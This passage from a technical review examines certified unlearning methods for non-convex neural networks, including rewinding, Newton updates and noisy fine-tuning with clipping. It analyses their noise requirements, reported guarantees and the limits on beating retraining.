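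Chourasia and Shah also unlearn by noisy gradient descent. For smooth, bounded, non-convex losses, they prove that the number of gradient computations this avoids compared with retraining grows at least in proportion to d · n · log(n/k). However, their guarantee doesn't use retraining as the reference, and it bounds the Rényi divergence in only one direction. Chien and colleagues point out that a one-directional bound therefore can't limit false alarms and misses at the same time.

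### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

The methods so far require noise throughout training. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) avoids this by relying on the original and retrained runs starting from the same point and separating gradually. The developer trains for T steps of ordinary gradient descent and saves a checkpoint of the parameters U steps before the end. To remove the forget set, they return to the checkpoint, run the last U steps on the retain set alone, and add Gaussian noise once. The reference model starts from the same initial parameters, takes all T steps on the retain set, and receives the same noise.

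In the two-valley example, rewinding far enough returns the model to near the top of the hill, from which it can still reach the other valley. If nobody saved a checkpoint, the developer can reconstruct one by solving for the parameters before each step, which is possible when η is below 1/M. In Mu and Klabjan's tests, the reconstruction worked well for up to about half of the training steps, after which errors accumulated.

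Their proof bounds the final gap by

Δ = 2kL/(Mn) · [(1 + ηMn/(n − k))^(T−U) − 1] · (1 + ηM)^U

where L is an upper limit on the length of each record's gradient. The expression in square brackets covers the steps before the checkpoint, when the deleted records were pushing the original run away from the retrained one. The last factor covers the U repeated steps. Both runs now use the same data, but each step may still stretch the gap that already exists.

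Mu and Klabjan state an (ε, δ) guarantee, but because Δ is a fixed limit and the noise is Gaussian, μ = Δ/σ also holds. The table shows the noise needed for μ = 0.27 after deleting 10 of 10,000 records, with L = M = 1 and η = 0.01.

| Share of training repeated | σ for a run of 100 steps | σ for a run of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.012 | 157 |
| 50% | 0.0079 | 155 |
| 90% | 0.0019 | 98 |
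| 99% | 0.0002 | 15 |

The short run needs only a little noise, even if the developer repeats just a tenth of the training. Repeating half of the long run barely helps, because the proof assumes that the earliest differences have the longest time to grow. The outcome depends mainly on ηMT, which is 1 for the short run and 10 for the long one. When ηMT is large, the method needs either an enormous amount of noise or almost complete retraining.

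One might hope that a condition weaker than convexity would shorten this distance. Mu and Klabjan consider the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires, for some constant q > 0, that

½‖gradient‖² ≥ q · (loss − lowest possible loss)

Under this condition, the loss is at its lowest wherever the gradient is zero, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a higher valley. The two-valley loss with a small tilt fails this condition. The loss (ab − 1)² from the first section satisfies it away from the origin, since half its squared gradient is 2(a² + b²) times the loss. Mu and Klabjan cite earlier work showing that networks with many more parameters than they need satisfy the condition near their starting values.

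The condition allows more than one lowest point. The loss (ab − 1)² is zero at a = b = 1 and also at a = 2, b = ½. Two runs can therefore reach equally good models that are far apart, and the developer still has to hide the distance between them. Mu and Klabjan use the condition to bound the unlearned model's error on new data, but the certificate doesn't depend on it. Their error bound includes a term proportional to σ√d, so heavy noise still damages a model with many parameters.

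They tested the method on two networks, one that predicted the length of hospital stays and an 18-layer image classifier that labelled photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female. They removed all the data of some patients or celebrities, 1 to 2 per cent of the total, and added noise with σ = 0.01. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

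Unlearning that repeated about a tenth of the image classifier's training lowered its AUC on the deleted celebrities from 0.999 to 0.924. Complete retraining without noise gave 0.946. On test images, unlearning lowered the AUC from 0.984 to 0.948, while retraining kept it at 0.984, so the extra fall on the deleted celebrities is probably damage from the noise, not better forgetting. An attack that compared the models before and after unlearning also did worse against the unlearned model (AUC 0.77) than against the retrained one (0.81). Since the retrained model contains no trace of the deleted images, the lower score can't mean that unlearning removed more.

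The proof covers only gradients computed from all the data, but Mu and Klabjan used large batches in their experiments to save computation.

### Random batches

Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extended the proof to random batches. With random batches, two runs can separate just because they draw different records. The proof avoids this by pairing the runs so that they draw the same retained records whenever possible. This is valid because a certificate concerns only the distribution of each model separately, which pairing does not change.

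Even with pairing, the size of the gap depends on which batches are drawn. If 10 of 10,000 records must be deleted, a random batch of 100 contains at least one of them about 10 per cent of the time, but in an unlucky run far more of the batches could contain one. Mu and Klabjan therefore bound the average squared gap, Σ², instead of the largest possible gap. By Markov's inequality, the gap exceeds Σ/√δ with probability at most δ, so noise calibrated to Σ/√δ gives an (ε, 2δ) guarantee.

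They describe the effect of this step as small, but at δ = 10⁻⁵ it multiplies the noise by 316. The guarantee also has no corresponding μ, because the bound on the gap can fail with probability δ.

For strongly convex losses, the number of steps to repeat approaches a constant as training gets longer, so the saving over retraining can grow without limit. Continuing to train from the final model also has a certificate in this case, often a tighter one. For non-convex losses, only the rewinding method has a certificate, and differences can still grow at every step. In Mu and Klabjan's experiments, continuing from the final model sometimes got stuck at a point where the gradient was zero, and rewinding avoided this.

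### A Newton step inside a ball

*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind the review *SoK*) adapts the Newton update instead. Without convexity, the Hessian may have directions with zero or negative curvature, so the update can be arbitrarily large or point uphill. There is also no limit on the distance between the old and retrained models.

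They deal with the first problem by adding λ to the curvature in every direction when they calculate the step, with λ larger than the largest curvature of the retain loss. For the second, they keep the parameters in a ball of radius B during training. If the curvature changes by at most ρ times the distance moved, the gap after the update is at most

2B(ρB + λ)/(λ + h)

where h is the smallest curvature of the retain loss at the old parameters. The developer then adds Gaussian noise for a gap of this size.

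This bound is no better than a trivial one at a point where some direction has zero or negative curvature. There h is not positive, so the fraction (ρB + λ)/(λ + h) is at least 1 and the bound is at least 2B, but any two points in a ball of radius B are at most 2B apart anyway. A developer could leave the old parameters unchanged, add noise for a gap of 2B, and get a certificate at least as good. The bound falls below 2B only if h is greater than ρB. It also doesn't depend on how many records the developer deletes, which would be convenient for a large hazardous set, but this is only because the noise is already enough to hide the difference between any two models in the ball.

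Zhang and colleagues' measurements fit this interpretation. When they increased λ from 0 to 10,000 on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the calculated bound fell from 35,078 to 43.8, but the actual distance from the retrained model only fell from 26.5 to 26.2. A larger λ shortens the Newton step, so the unlearned model was closest to the retrained one when the update barely changed it.

Inverting the full Hessian is too expensive for most networks, so they estimate the step from a sample of retained records. A corrected version of the paper from April 2026 changes the bound for this faster method. The original had misread the notation of an earlier result and left out a factor of λ + M in one term. The corrected bound adds

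(32√(ln(d/p)) · (λ + M)/(λ + h) + 1/8) · MB

to the bound for the exact step, where p is the probability that the estimate fails. The correction also requires a minimum sample size. In the original version, most of this term disappeared for large λ. Now it doesn't. With a million parameters, p = 0.1 and M = 1, the total bound for very large λ rises from about 2.1B to about 131B, so the same certificate needs about 60 times as much noise. Zhang and colleagues state that the correction doesn't affect their contributions or conclusions, and the algorithm is indeed the same apart from the condition on sample size.

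The guarantees in their experiments were already very loose. They fixed ε at 1,000 in one test and δ at 0.1 in another. A guarantee with both values corresponds to a μ of about 43, while Dong and colleagues call μ = 3 basically non-private.

The unlearned CIFAR-10 network scored 87.8 out of 100 on the deleted images, compared with 88.0 for the original network and 82.7 for the retrained one, so the update removed very little of the advantage from training on these images. The results were more favourable to unlearning when Zhang and colleagues trained the networks on the deleted images again. The unlearned network took 25 passes through them to reach a fixed loss, compared with 17 for the retrained network. Unlearning was also more than ten times faster than retraining.

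### The constants a developer would need

All these certificates of removal require a finite M, which standard networks may not have. Many networks use the function max(0, x) between their layers. Its slope jumps at zero, so the gradient of the loss can jump too, in which case no finite M exists. Smoother functions avoid the jumps, but a finite M still requires a limit on the parameters, and M can be enormous even then. For the loss (ab − 1)², the largest curvature at a = b = r is 6r² − 2, which is 4 at r = 1 and 598 at r = 10. With ten factors in the product instead of two, it would grow like r¹⁸. Chien and Li add that current proofs treat all of a network's parameters as one long list, which makes such constants larger than they would be for individual layers.

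| Method | Form of the guarantee | Constants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin unlearning (Chien and colleagues) | Rényi | M, L, B and the log-Sobolev constant |
| Noisy gradient descent (Chourasia and Shah) | Rényi, in one direction and without retraining as the reference | M and limits on the loss |
| Rewinding with full gradients (Mu and Klabjan) | (ε, δ), which converts to μ = Δ/σ | M and L |
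| Rewinding with random batches (Mu and Klabjan) | (ε, 2δ), with no corresponding μ | M and a limit on the randomness of batch gradients |
| Newton step in a ball (Zhang and colleagues) | (ε, δ), which converts to μ if the Hessian is exact | ρ, h and B, and M for the faster version |

In experiments on rewinding with full gradients, Mu and Klabjan estimated M and L by sampling. The largest value in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum, but the proof needs an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues treated M and ρ as adjustable settings because calculating them can be intractable. They acknowledge that this makes the stated level of certification imprecise.

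A modest error in M can make the certified μ far too small. In the earlier example with 1,000 steps, suppose the developer repeats a tenth of the training and uses M = 1, but the true value is 1.2. The correct limit on the gap is then about six times the calculated one, so a certificate that states μ = 0.27 should state μ = 1.6. The unlearned model's behaviour would not reveal the mistake.

A developer can enforce L by clipping gradients and B by moving the parameters back into the ball. No similar change to the training steps enforces M, so a certificate for a standard network has to work without it.

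## Noisy fine-tuning with clipping: a certificate for any loss

Koloskova and colleagues base a certificate of removal only on limits to the length of the vectors used during unlearning. Developers can enforce these limits, whereas they cannot force a network's loss to be smooth. The method, noisy fine-tuning, works for any network, any loss and any way of training the original model. However, the noise has to hide the largest difference that the limits allow, which may be far larger than the difference the forget set made.

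### The algorithm

Clipping a vector to radius C means scaling it down to length C if it is longer, and otherwise leaving it alone. The developer writes all the parameters of the trained model as one long vector and then takes these steps:

1. Clip the parameters to radius C₀.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a random batch from the retain set, and clip it to radius C₁.
3. Multiply every parameter by 1 − ηλ (weight decay), then subtract η times the clipped gradient.
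4. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a total of T noisy steps.
6. Fine-tune the model on the retain set in the ordinary way, without clipping or noise.

The reference model is a retrained model that has gone through the same six steps.

The final fine-tuning restores accuracy. It can't weaken the certificate because it uses only the retain set, which makes it post-processing, so the developer can run it for any number of steps with any optimiser. But the noisy steps have to be plain gradient steps, because the proof assumes that only the parameters pass from one step to the next, while optimisers such as Adam also carry forward running averages of earlier gradients.

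### Why clipping is enough

A proof of this kind requires bounds on how far apart the two runs can start and how much farther apart one step can move them. Strong convexity provides the first bound and smoothness the second, but clipping provides both without assuming either property of the loss.

Two vectors of length C₀ or less are at most 2C₀ apart, even if the original and retrained models ended in different valleys of the loss or one of them was never trained. Similarly, two clipped gradients differ by at most 2C₁, so one step adds at most 2ηC₁ to the distance between the models, even where the gradient is discontinuous.

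With clipping, each step also adds at most a fixed amount to the gap, whereas smoothness alone allows each step to increase it by a percentage, which compounds. If η = 0.01 and C₁ = 1, each clipped step adds at most 0.02, so 1,000 steps add at most 20.

The developer chooses C₀ and C₁ and enforces them in the code, so the certificate doesn't depend on an estimate such as M, which could be wrong. The same noise is enough for any number of deleted records, whether one document or a tenth of the data. But more training data doesn't reduce the noise, whereas for a strongly convex loss the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

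### The guarantee as a single μ

Koloskova and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of ε and δ and prove it with Rényi divergence. They don't give a μ, but you can derive one from their two limits using the shifted interpolation of Bok and colleagues. That method requires a limit on the gap at every step, which clipping can provide just as well as contraction.

Without weight decay, the shifts have to close the initial gap of 2C₀ and the T additions of 2ηC₁. The sum of their squares is smallest when all the shifts are equal, so each is 2(C₀ + ηC₁T)/T. Each shift contributes its length divided by σ, and by the composition rule T equal contributions amount to √T times one of them:

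μ = 2(C₀ + ηC₁T)/(σ√T)

The guarantee also holds when batches are random. Both runs train on the same retain set, so the proof can compare them on the same batches and apply the formula to every possible sequence of batches. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that the guarantee holds even against an observer who knows the model's initial weights and the order of the training data.

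The formula agrees with the original proof, where the bound on the Rényi divergence of order a is aμ²/2 with exactly this μ. Koloskova and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 then sets the noise at

σ = 3√(log(1/δ)) · (C₀ + ηC₁T)/(ε√T)

which gives μ = 2ε/(3√(log(1/δ))). For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is 0.20. The exact conversion allows 0.27, so the theorem is valid but asks for over a third more noise than necessary.

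### Spreading the noise does not reduce it

Output perturbation is a simpler way to get the same certificate. It clips the trained model to C₀ and adds noise once, with σ = 2C₀/μ. Koloskova and colleagues use it as a baseline and argue that noisy fine-tuning needs much less noise at each step. The table shows the noise for μ = 0.27 with C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, η = 0.01 and no weight decay.

| Method | σ for each step | Standard deviation of all the noise added together |
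|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation | 148 | 148 |
| 1 noisy step | 149 | 149 |
| 10 noisy steps | 49 | 156 |
| 200 noisy steps | 21 | 296 |
| 1,000 noisy steps | 28 | 889 |

The noise per step is smallest when T = C₀/(ηC₁), which is 200 here. With more steps, the growth of the gap outweighs the benefit of spreading the noise. Dolgova and Stich prove that for given values of η, C₀ and C₁, this kind of analysis can't certify less noise per step, however many steps the developer takes. Without weight decay, the minimum is 4√(ηC₀C₁)/μ.

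Lowering the learning rate reduces this minimum. Koloskova and colleagues note that if η shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the noise per step tends to zero as T grows. But all of this noise ends up in the model. The sum of T independent draws has a standard deviation of σ√T, and rearranging the formula for μ gives

σ√T = 2(C₀ + ηC₁T)/μ

This is always more than 2C₀/μ, the noise that output perturbation needs. At the best number of steps, it is exactly twice as much. So without weight decay, noisy fine-tuning spreads the noise over many steps but doesn't reduce the total.

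No proof that covers every loss can bring the total noise below 2C₀/μ. Where the loss is flat, the gradients are zero, and T noisy steps have the same effect as adding noise with standard deviation σ√T once. Two models at opposite edges of the ball then produce bell curves whose centers are exactly 2C₀ apart. In the earlier example with two valleys, the total noise for μ = 0.27 is therefore at least 7.8.

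The advantage of many small steps would have to come from the gradients, which could repair some of the damage between one draw of noise and the next. Clipping leaves them little room to do this. The part of the final model that isn't noise is the clipped starting point plus all the gradient steps, so its length is at most

R = C₀ + ηC₁T

The noise has a standard deviation of 2R/μ in each parameter, so its length across d parameters is about 2√d/μ times R. For 20,000 parameters and μ = 0.27, the noise is about 1,000 times as long as everything else in the model. Output perturbation has the same ratio, with R = C₀.

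### What weight decay changes

With weight decay, every step multiplies the parameters by c = 1 − ηλ, which shrinks the gap between the two runs along with any noise already in the model. After T steps, the part of the model that isn't noise has a length of at most

R = c^T · C₀ + (1 − c^T) · C₁/λ

The first term is what remains of the clipped model, and the second limits what the gradient steps can contribute. The accumulated noise has standard deviation

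S = σ√((1 − c^(2T))/(1 − c²))

and the best choice of shifts gives μ = 2R/S. This again matches the Rényi bound in Koloskova and colleagues' appendix, which holds whenever ηλ is below 1. Their simplified formula for weight decay also requires ηλ to be above ½, which means that each step removes more than half of every parameter.

The influence of C₀ now fades exponentially, so the developer can start with a large radius with little drawback. The noise can also be much smaller. With λ = 50 and the other settings from the table, c is 0.5, and 11 steps reduce R from 20 to 0.21. The accumulated noise for μ = 0.27 is about 1.6 instead of 148.

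However, weight decay shrinks the model in the same proportion as the noise, so S is still 2/μ times R, just as the noise in output perturbation is 2/μ times C₀. This ratio matters much more than the size of the weights alone. For example, in a network that uses max(0, x) between its layers and has no constant terms, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which class gets the highest score.

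A developer could get the same μ with the same noise by clipping the trained model to 0.21 and adding noise once. All of the 0.21 would then come from the trained model, whereas with weight decay at most 0.01 does, and the rest comes from clipped gradients that the developer computes on a very noisy model. Koloskova and colleagues warn that too much weight decay may harm accuracy, though they present the exponential fading of C₀ as an advantage.

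### Clipping the whole model at every step

Koloskova and colleagues also propose a variant called model clipping. The developer first clips the trained model to radius C₀ and adds noise with standard deviation σ₀. At every later step, they update the parameters using the gradient on the retain set, without clipping the gradient, then clip the resulting parameters to radius C₂ and add noise with standard deviation σ.

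After the clipping, the two models are at most 2C₂ apart, so the last step alone guarantees μ = 2C₂/σ. The earlier steps strengthen the guarantee by lowering δ while ε stays the same. If the models satisfy an (ε, δ) guarantee before a step, they satisfy (ε, θδ) after it, where θ is the δ that the conversion formula gives for this ε and μ = 2C₂/σ. This is because δ bounds how much of one model's probability exceeds e^ε times the other's, and the noise in each step reduces that excess to at most a fraction θ of its previous size.

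For example, if σ = C₂ and ε = 1, then θ = 0.51. Each step roughly halves δ, so 18 steps bring it below 10⁻⁵ regardless of the starting noise. Output perturbation with the same radius would need σ = 7.5C₂ to reach this guarantee in one step.

The repeated clipping removes most of what the model has learned, though. With 20,000 parameters and σ = C₂, the noise added in one step has a norm about 141 times the clipping radius. The next clipping scales the whole vector, including what remains of the trained weights, down to about 1/141 of its length. After three such rounds, less than a millionth of the trained weights remains. Gradient steps on the retain set can add new information, but later clipping scales that down too.

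### Savings compared with retraining

Koloskova and colleagues tested both versions on small image classifiers. They used a two-layer network with about 4,000 parameters for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and a convolutional network with about 20,000 for the photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained each network on all the data, chose a random 10 per cent as the forget set, and aimed for a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The noisy phase took fewer than 100 steps, less than a third of a pass through the CIFAR-10 retain set. The rest of the computation went into ordinary fine-tuning.

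The table shows how many epochs (passes through the data) each method needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 35% | 11 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 45% | 23 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Here "gradient clipping" means the version with C₀ and C₁. The two clipping methods saved a third to a half of the epochs needed to reach 30 per cent accuracy, but only 20 to 23 per cent of those needed to reach 50 per cent. On MNIST, both were more accurate than retraining and output perturbation at every budget from one to ten epochs. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage over retraining narrows as the budget grows, and that a developer with enough computing power may do best to retrain.

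They used different settings for different budgets. A developer who tunes the settings on the real model has to include the search in the certificate, because picking the most accurate of several noisy models uses information from all of them. The guarantee then weakens by the composition rule, as it does when a developer releases several versions.

### How strong the tested certificates were

Koloskova and colleagues' appendix lists C₀, C₁, η, λ, T and σ for the gradient-clipping runs, which is enough to calculate μ. For every MNIST and CIFAR-10 setting listed with a target of ε = 1, μ is 1.41, which corresponds to ε of about 6.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Guaranteeing ε = 1 at that δ requires μ = 0.27, and therefore about five times as much noise.

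The listed values of σ match the last formula in the proof of Theorem 4.1, which contains ε but not δ. The noise calculation therefore seems to omit the step that converts Rényi divergence into an (ε, δ) guarantee. This doesn't affect the theorem, but the tested models have a much weaker certificate than the paper reports. If a reference model fails a danger test once in a million draws, the unlearned model can fail up to about 420 times in a million at μ = 1.41, compared with 3.7 times at μ = 0.27.

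This also makes the comparison with output perturbation unfair. For the baseline, Koloskova and colleagues used the classical formula for Gaussian noise, which gives μ = 0.21, so the baseline had to meet a far stricter guarantee. In six of the ten MNIST budgets, gradient clipping consisted of a single noisy step with C₀ = 0.01 and σ = 0.028, while output perturbation with the same C₀ used σ = 0.097. At equal μ and with these settings, a single step of gradient clipping needs twice as much noise as output perturbation, because the gradient can widen the gap. The lower noise in these runs therefore comes from the weaker guarantee.

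It is harder to say how much of the saving over retraining would remain at the intended strength. Koloskova and colleagues also ran gradient clipping with a target of ε = 0.1. By the same calculation, those runs have μ = 0.45, which corresponds to ε of about 1.8, still a weaker guarantee than a true ε = 1. They were already significantly less accurate than the runs labelled ε = 1, especially on CIFAR-10.

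For model clipping, the appendix gives C₂, σ and the number of steps but not the starting noise σ₀, so readers can't recalculate the guarantee. In the CIFAR-10 settings, the listed steps reduce δ only by a factor of about 20 to 60 at ε = 1. To reach δ = 10⁻⁵, the starting noise would have to be roughly three quarters of what output perturbation requires for the same C₀.

### What survives the noisy steps

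Koloskova and colleagues plot the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network during and after gradient clipping, with C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, η = 0.01 and λ = 50. The plot's caption gives 30 noisy steps with σ = 0.25, but the appendix gives 11 steps with σ = 0.257 and the same other settings. The certificate barely changes, with μ = 1.39 for the caption's values and 1.41 for the appendix's.

Accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy steps. After about one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, the network had overtaken one retraining from scratch. Koloskova and colleagues take this as a sign that the noisy steps don't erase everything the network had learned.

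The settings make this explanation doubtful. Because ηλ is 0.5, each step halves the trained weights, so only 1/2,048 of the clipped model remains after 11 steps, and far less after 30. That remainder has a length of at most 0.01, while the accumulated noise has a length of about 42. The clipped gradients could add at most another 0.2.

The noise itself may explain part of the quick recovery. Retraining also starts from random weights, and their size can affect how fast a network learns. Random weights with a standard deviation of 0.3 may have been a better starting point for this network than the usual ones. Fine-tuning a network made only of such noise would test this, but Koloskova and colleagues report no such run. If that network learned just as quickly, the speedup over retraining would have nothing to do with the original model.

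### Unlearning only the last layers

Since the noise grows with the number of parameters, it helps to apply unlearning to as few of them as possible. Koloskova and colleagues took ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, pretrained on the public ImageNet collection. They replaced its last layer with a new three-layer head, which has about 18,000 parameters for ten classes if it receives the usual 512 features. They trained only the head on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), then applied noisy fine-tuning to the head alone.

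The certificate still covers the whole model. The rest of the network never trained on the forget set and didn't change, so it is identical in the unlearned and reference models.

These models were much more accurate, but unlearning saved less training. On CIFAR-10, the unlearned model reached 85 per cent accuracy in 9 epochs, about 10 per cent faster than retraining the head. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60 per cent in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. The listed noise again corresponds to μ = 1.41.

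A developer could use this approach if the hazardous data entered only in a late stage of training that changed a small, separate set of parameters. It doesn't help if the data were part of the main training run, because every layer has learned from them. For a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, a certificate of μ = 0.27 would mean that when the final fine-tuning begins, the noise in the weights has a norm about 600,000 times that of everything else in them.

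## The cost in accuracy, and whether the certificate can beat retraining

In one noisy step, the clipped gradient moves the model by at most ηC₁, whatever the size of the network. The step also adds noise to each parameter separately, so the noise has a length of about σ√d, which grows with the number of parameters, d. With the settings behind Koloskova and colleagues' accuracy plot (η = 0.01, C₁ = 10, σ = 0.25), the gradient moves the model by at most 0.1 per step.

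| Parameters d | Length of the noise in one step | Noise relative to the largest gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 35 | 350 times |
| 5.5 million | 590 | 5,900 times |
| 1 billion | 7,900 | 79,000 times |

All three rows have the same μ of about 1.4, because μ doesn't depend on d. To reach μ = 0.27, the noise would have to be about five times as long in every row. The comparison is probably worse for real large networks. Their parameter vectors tend to be longer, so the developer has to clip them harder or raise C₀, which means more noise.

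A long noise vector did little harm in Pandey and colleagues' regressions, where only the noise along a record's feature vector affects its prediction, and that feature vector has a length of about 1. The input vector to a layer of a deep network is usually much longer. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, each about 1 in size. Adding noise with σ = 0.25 to each weight changes the sum by about 0.25 × √4,096 = 16. Such sums are normally around 1, so the next layer receives mostly noise. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that this "curse of dimensionality" makes very large models harder to certify.

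With a strongly convex loss, more computation solves the problem. Doikov and Koloskova bound the average distance between the released model and the retrained one by √(r² + σ²d), where r is the gap before adding noise. Because σ is proportional to r, further steps shrink both terms, and the number of passes needed through the data grows only with the logarithm of d. Noisy fine-tuning can't do this because its noise must scale with the clipping radii, which don't shrink as the model improves.

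Dolgova and Stich tried noisy fine-tuning on ViT-Tiny, an image network with about 5.5 million parameters and the same basic design as a language model. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 per cent to below 20 per cent, where guessing gives 10, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. At their usual batch size, 300 steps cover less than half of the retain set, so longer training might have helped, but it would also use up the time that unlearning was supposed to save.

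### The least noise per step

Dolgova and Stich also prove how little noise the existing analysis can certify when the developer uses weight decay. Written in terms of μ, the limits are

σ² ≥ (4/μ²) · η(2 − ηλ) · (2 − λC₀/C₁) · C₀C₁, if λC₀ is below C₁

σ² > (4/μ²) · η(2 − ηλ) · C₁²/λ, otherwise

They hold for any number of steps. In the example above, C₀ is 20 and λ is 50, so the second line applies and gives σ > 0.35/μ. For μ = 0.27, σ must exceed 1.28, so in a network with a billion parameters the noise in each step would have a length of about 40,000.

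This result applies only to the Rényi argument behind noisy fine-tuning, which can't produce a certificate below these values. Dolgova and Stich acknowledge that another analysis or algorithm might need less noise. Without weight decay, however, any proof that covers all losses and all starting models requires total noise of at least 2C₀/μ.

### The same steps from random weights

Dolgova and Stich's main argument is about time. It shows that a certificate covering all starting models conflicts with the purpose of unlearning:

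1. The certificate holds for any two starting models, since it requires only that the developer clip them to radius C₀. One of them can be a network with random weights.
2. The developer fixes the number of noisy steps in advance, so both models go through the same procedure.
3. Suppose this procedure turns the trained model into an accurate one in far fewer steps than the fastest possible retraining.
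4. By the certificate, it must then turn random weights into an accurate model almost as often. But that would itself be a faster way to retrain, which contradicts the third step.

They conclude that such a method can't both guarantee good accuracy and be much faster than retraining. Gunn's argument about the blank model leads to a similar conclusion.

The first premise is true of Koloskova and colleagues' theorem, but certified removal doesn't require it. The definition compares the original model with the retrained one, and neither of them is random. The argument wouldn't apply to a proof that used the closeness of these two models.

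The second premise is true of the noisy steps but not of the ordinary fine-tuning that follows, which a developer might stop once the model is accurate enough. The argument against the method still holds, because how long fine-tuning takes depends only on the noisy model it starts from, and the certificate makes the noisy models produced from the trained and random starts hard to tell apart. So if fine-tuning usually takes fewer than ten epochs from the trained start, it must also usually take fewer than ten from the random start.

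An algorithm could avoid this by adjusting the earlier steps to the starting model. With a strongly convex loss, for example, it can run until the gradient on the retain set is small, which takes fewer steps if the starting model is already close to the minimum. In a deep network, a small gradient doesn't show that the model is where retraining would have ended.

What "almost as often" means depends on μ. Suppose unlearning fails to give an accurate model 10 per cent of the time. The same procedure started from random weights fails at most 16 per cent of the time if μ = 0.27, but up to 55 per cent if μ = 1.41. Dolgova and Stich concede that their argument assumes this higher failure rate has little effect on retraining time. The assumption is mild for a small μ, because a developer can check the accuracy and start again after a failure. At μ = 0.27, repeating the procedure until it succeeds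 takes at most about 7 per cent more computation from random weights than from the trained model. At μ = 1.41, it could take twice as much.

The savings of 20 to 50 per cent that Koloskova and colleagues report are consistent with the argument. Their experiments used a guarantee of μ = 1.41, which allows a saving of about half even against the best possible retraining. They also compared their method with one standard way of retraining, which may not be the fastest, since the noisy steps may simply have produced better random starting weights.

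Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025), in *When to Forget?*, derived the first upper and lower bounds on the computation time the best unlearning method needs for the hardest strongly convex loss, without access to the forget set. In this setting, whether unlearning can be faster than retraining depends on the dimension, the number of deleted records and the strength of the guarantee. No comparable theory exists for deep networks.

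### Noise in one block at a time

Dolgova and Stich propose two changes to noisy fine-tuning. The first is to divide the parameters into k blocks and apply the noisy steps to one block at a time while the others stay frozen. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network follows.

The certificate stays the same because of Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose two models are Δ apart, and their difference within each block has length z₁, z₂, …, z_k. The squares of these lengths add up to Δ². If each block receives noise with standard deviation σ, the composition rule gives

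μ² = (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_k²)/σ² = Δ²/σ²

which is what one draw of noise for the whole network would give. The full proof also has to cover the gradient steps, since the gradient for one block depends on the blocks that still carry traces of the forget set. Clipping limits that effect, as before. Every block must have its turn, because the forget set may have influenced all of them.

The method therefore doesn't reduce σ. By the end of the last block, every parameter has received as much noise as in the original method. Any benefit must come from the gradient steps between blocks, when most of the network is undisturbed.

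Using blocks can improve accuracy greatly. Dolgova and Stich removed all images of the digit 5 from a 4.4-million-parameter network for MNIST, with a target of ε = 75. Test accuracy was 14.2 per cent after standard noisy fine-tuning and 88.1 per cent with blocks, compared with 89.3 per cent for retraining. Both versions used the measured distance described below, so the improvement came from the blocks.

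It is less clear why they helped. If smaller disturbances were the reason, more blocks should help more, but on ViT-Tiny the number hardly mattered:

| Blocks | Lowest accuracy during unlearning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Time for the noisy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 89.7% | 1.5 seconds |
| 4 | 42% | 89.9% | 2.3 seconds |
| 8 | 40% | 89.7% | 4.0 seconds |
| 16 | 34% | 89.6% | 9.0 seconds |
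| 32 | 34% | 89.6% | 24.7 seconds |

These runs removed a random 10 per cent of the data with ε = 50. The block-wise method takes k times as many noisy steps in total, so some of its advantage over the standard method may come from the extra gradient steps.

How the blocks were formed also made little difference. Random rotations of each layer, which use a lot of memory, gave about the same accuracy as randomly assigning parameters to blocks or grouping whole layers. A developer could therefore use either of the last two methods on a large network to save memory.

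### A measured distance in place of the worst case

The second change drops the requirement that the certificate hold for every starting model. Dolgova and Stich remove the initial clipping and replace 2C₀ with Δ(ρ), a bound that the distance between the original and retrained models exceeds with probability at most ρ. If the two models are close, the noise can be much smaller. The certificate doesn't cover random weights, so the argument against fast unlearning no longer applies.

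To estimate the distance, they trained ten pairs of models before any deletion request arrived. Both runs in a pair had the same starting weights, random seeds and data order, but in one run they replaced the images to be removed with retained ones. This pairing is valid for the same reason as in the proof for rewinding with random batches. They then chose a cautious value from the ten distances, such as a high quantile. They used 0.25 for ViT-Tiny with a random 10 per cent removed, and 50 for ResNet-18.

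*Less Noise, Same Certificate* also replaces a worst case with a property of the actual data, but there the developer can calculate the curvature of the retain set and prove the bound. If none of ten measured pairs exceeds some distance, one can say with 95 per cent confidence only that a new pair will exceed it less than 26 per cent of the time. The chance of exceeding it has to be added to δ, so a guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁵ would need about 300,000 pairs without an exception. Dolgova and Stich avoid this by making the certificate conditional on the two models being no further apart than Δ(ρ).

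The more serious difficulty for hazardous data is that the measurement requires the retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid. Measuring ten pairs takes twenty training runs. On ResNet-18, retraining took about 44 minutes and unlearning less than one, so the measurement would start to save time after roughly twenty similar deletion requests. That could suit a company that often has to delete the data of randomly chosen users. A developer removing a single set of virology papers would need far more compute for the measurement than for retraining once.

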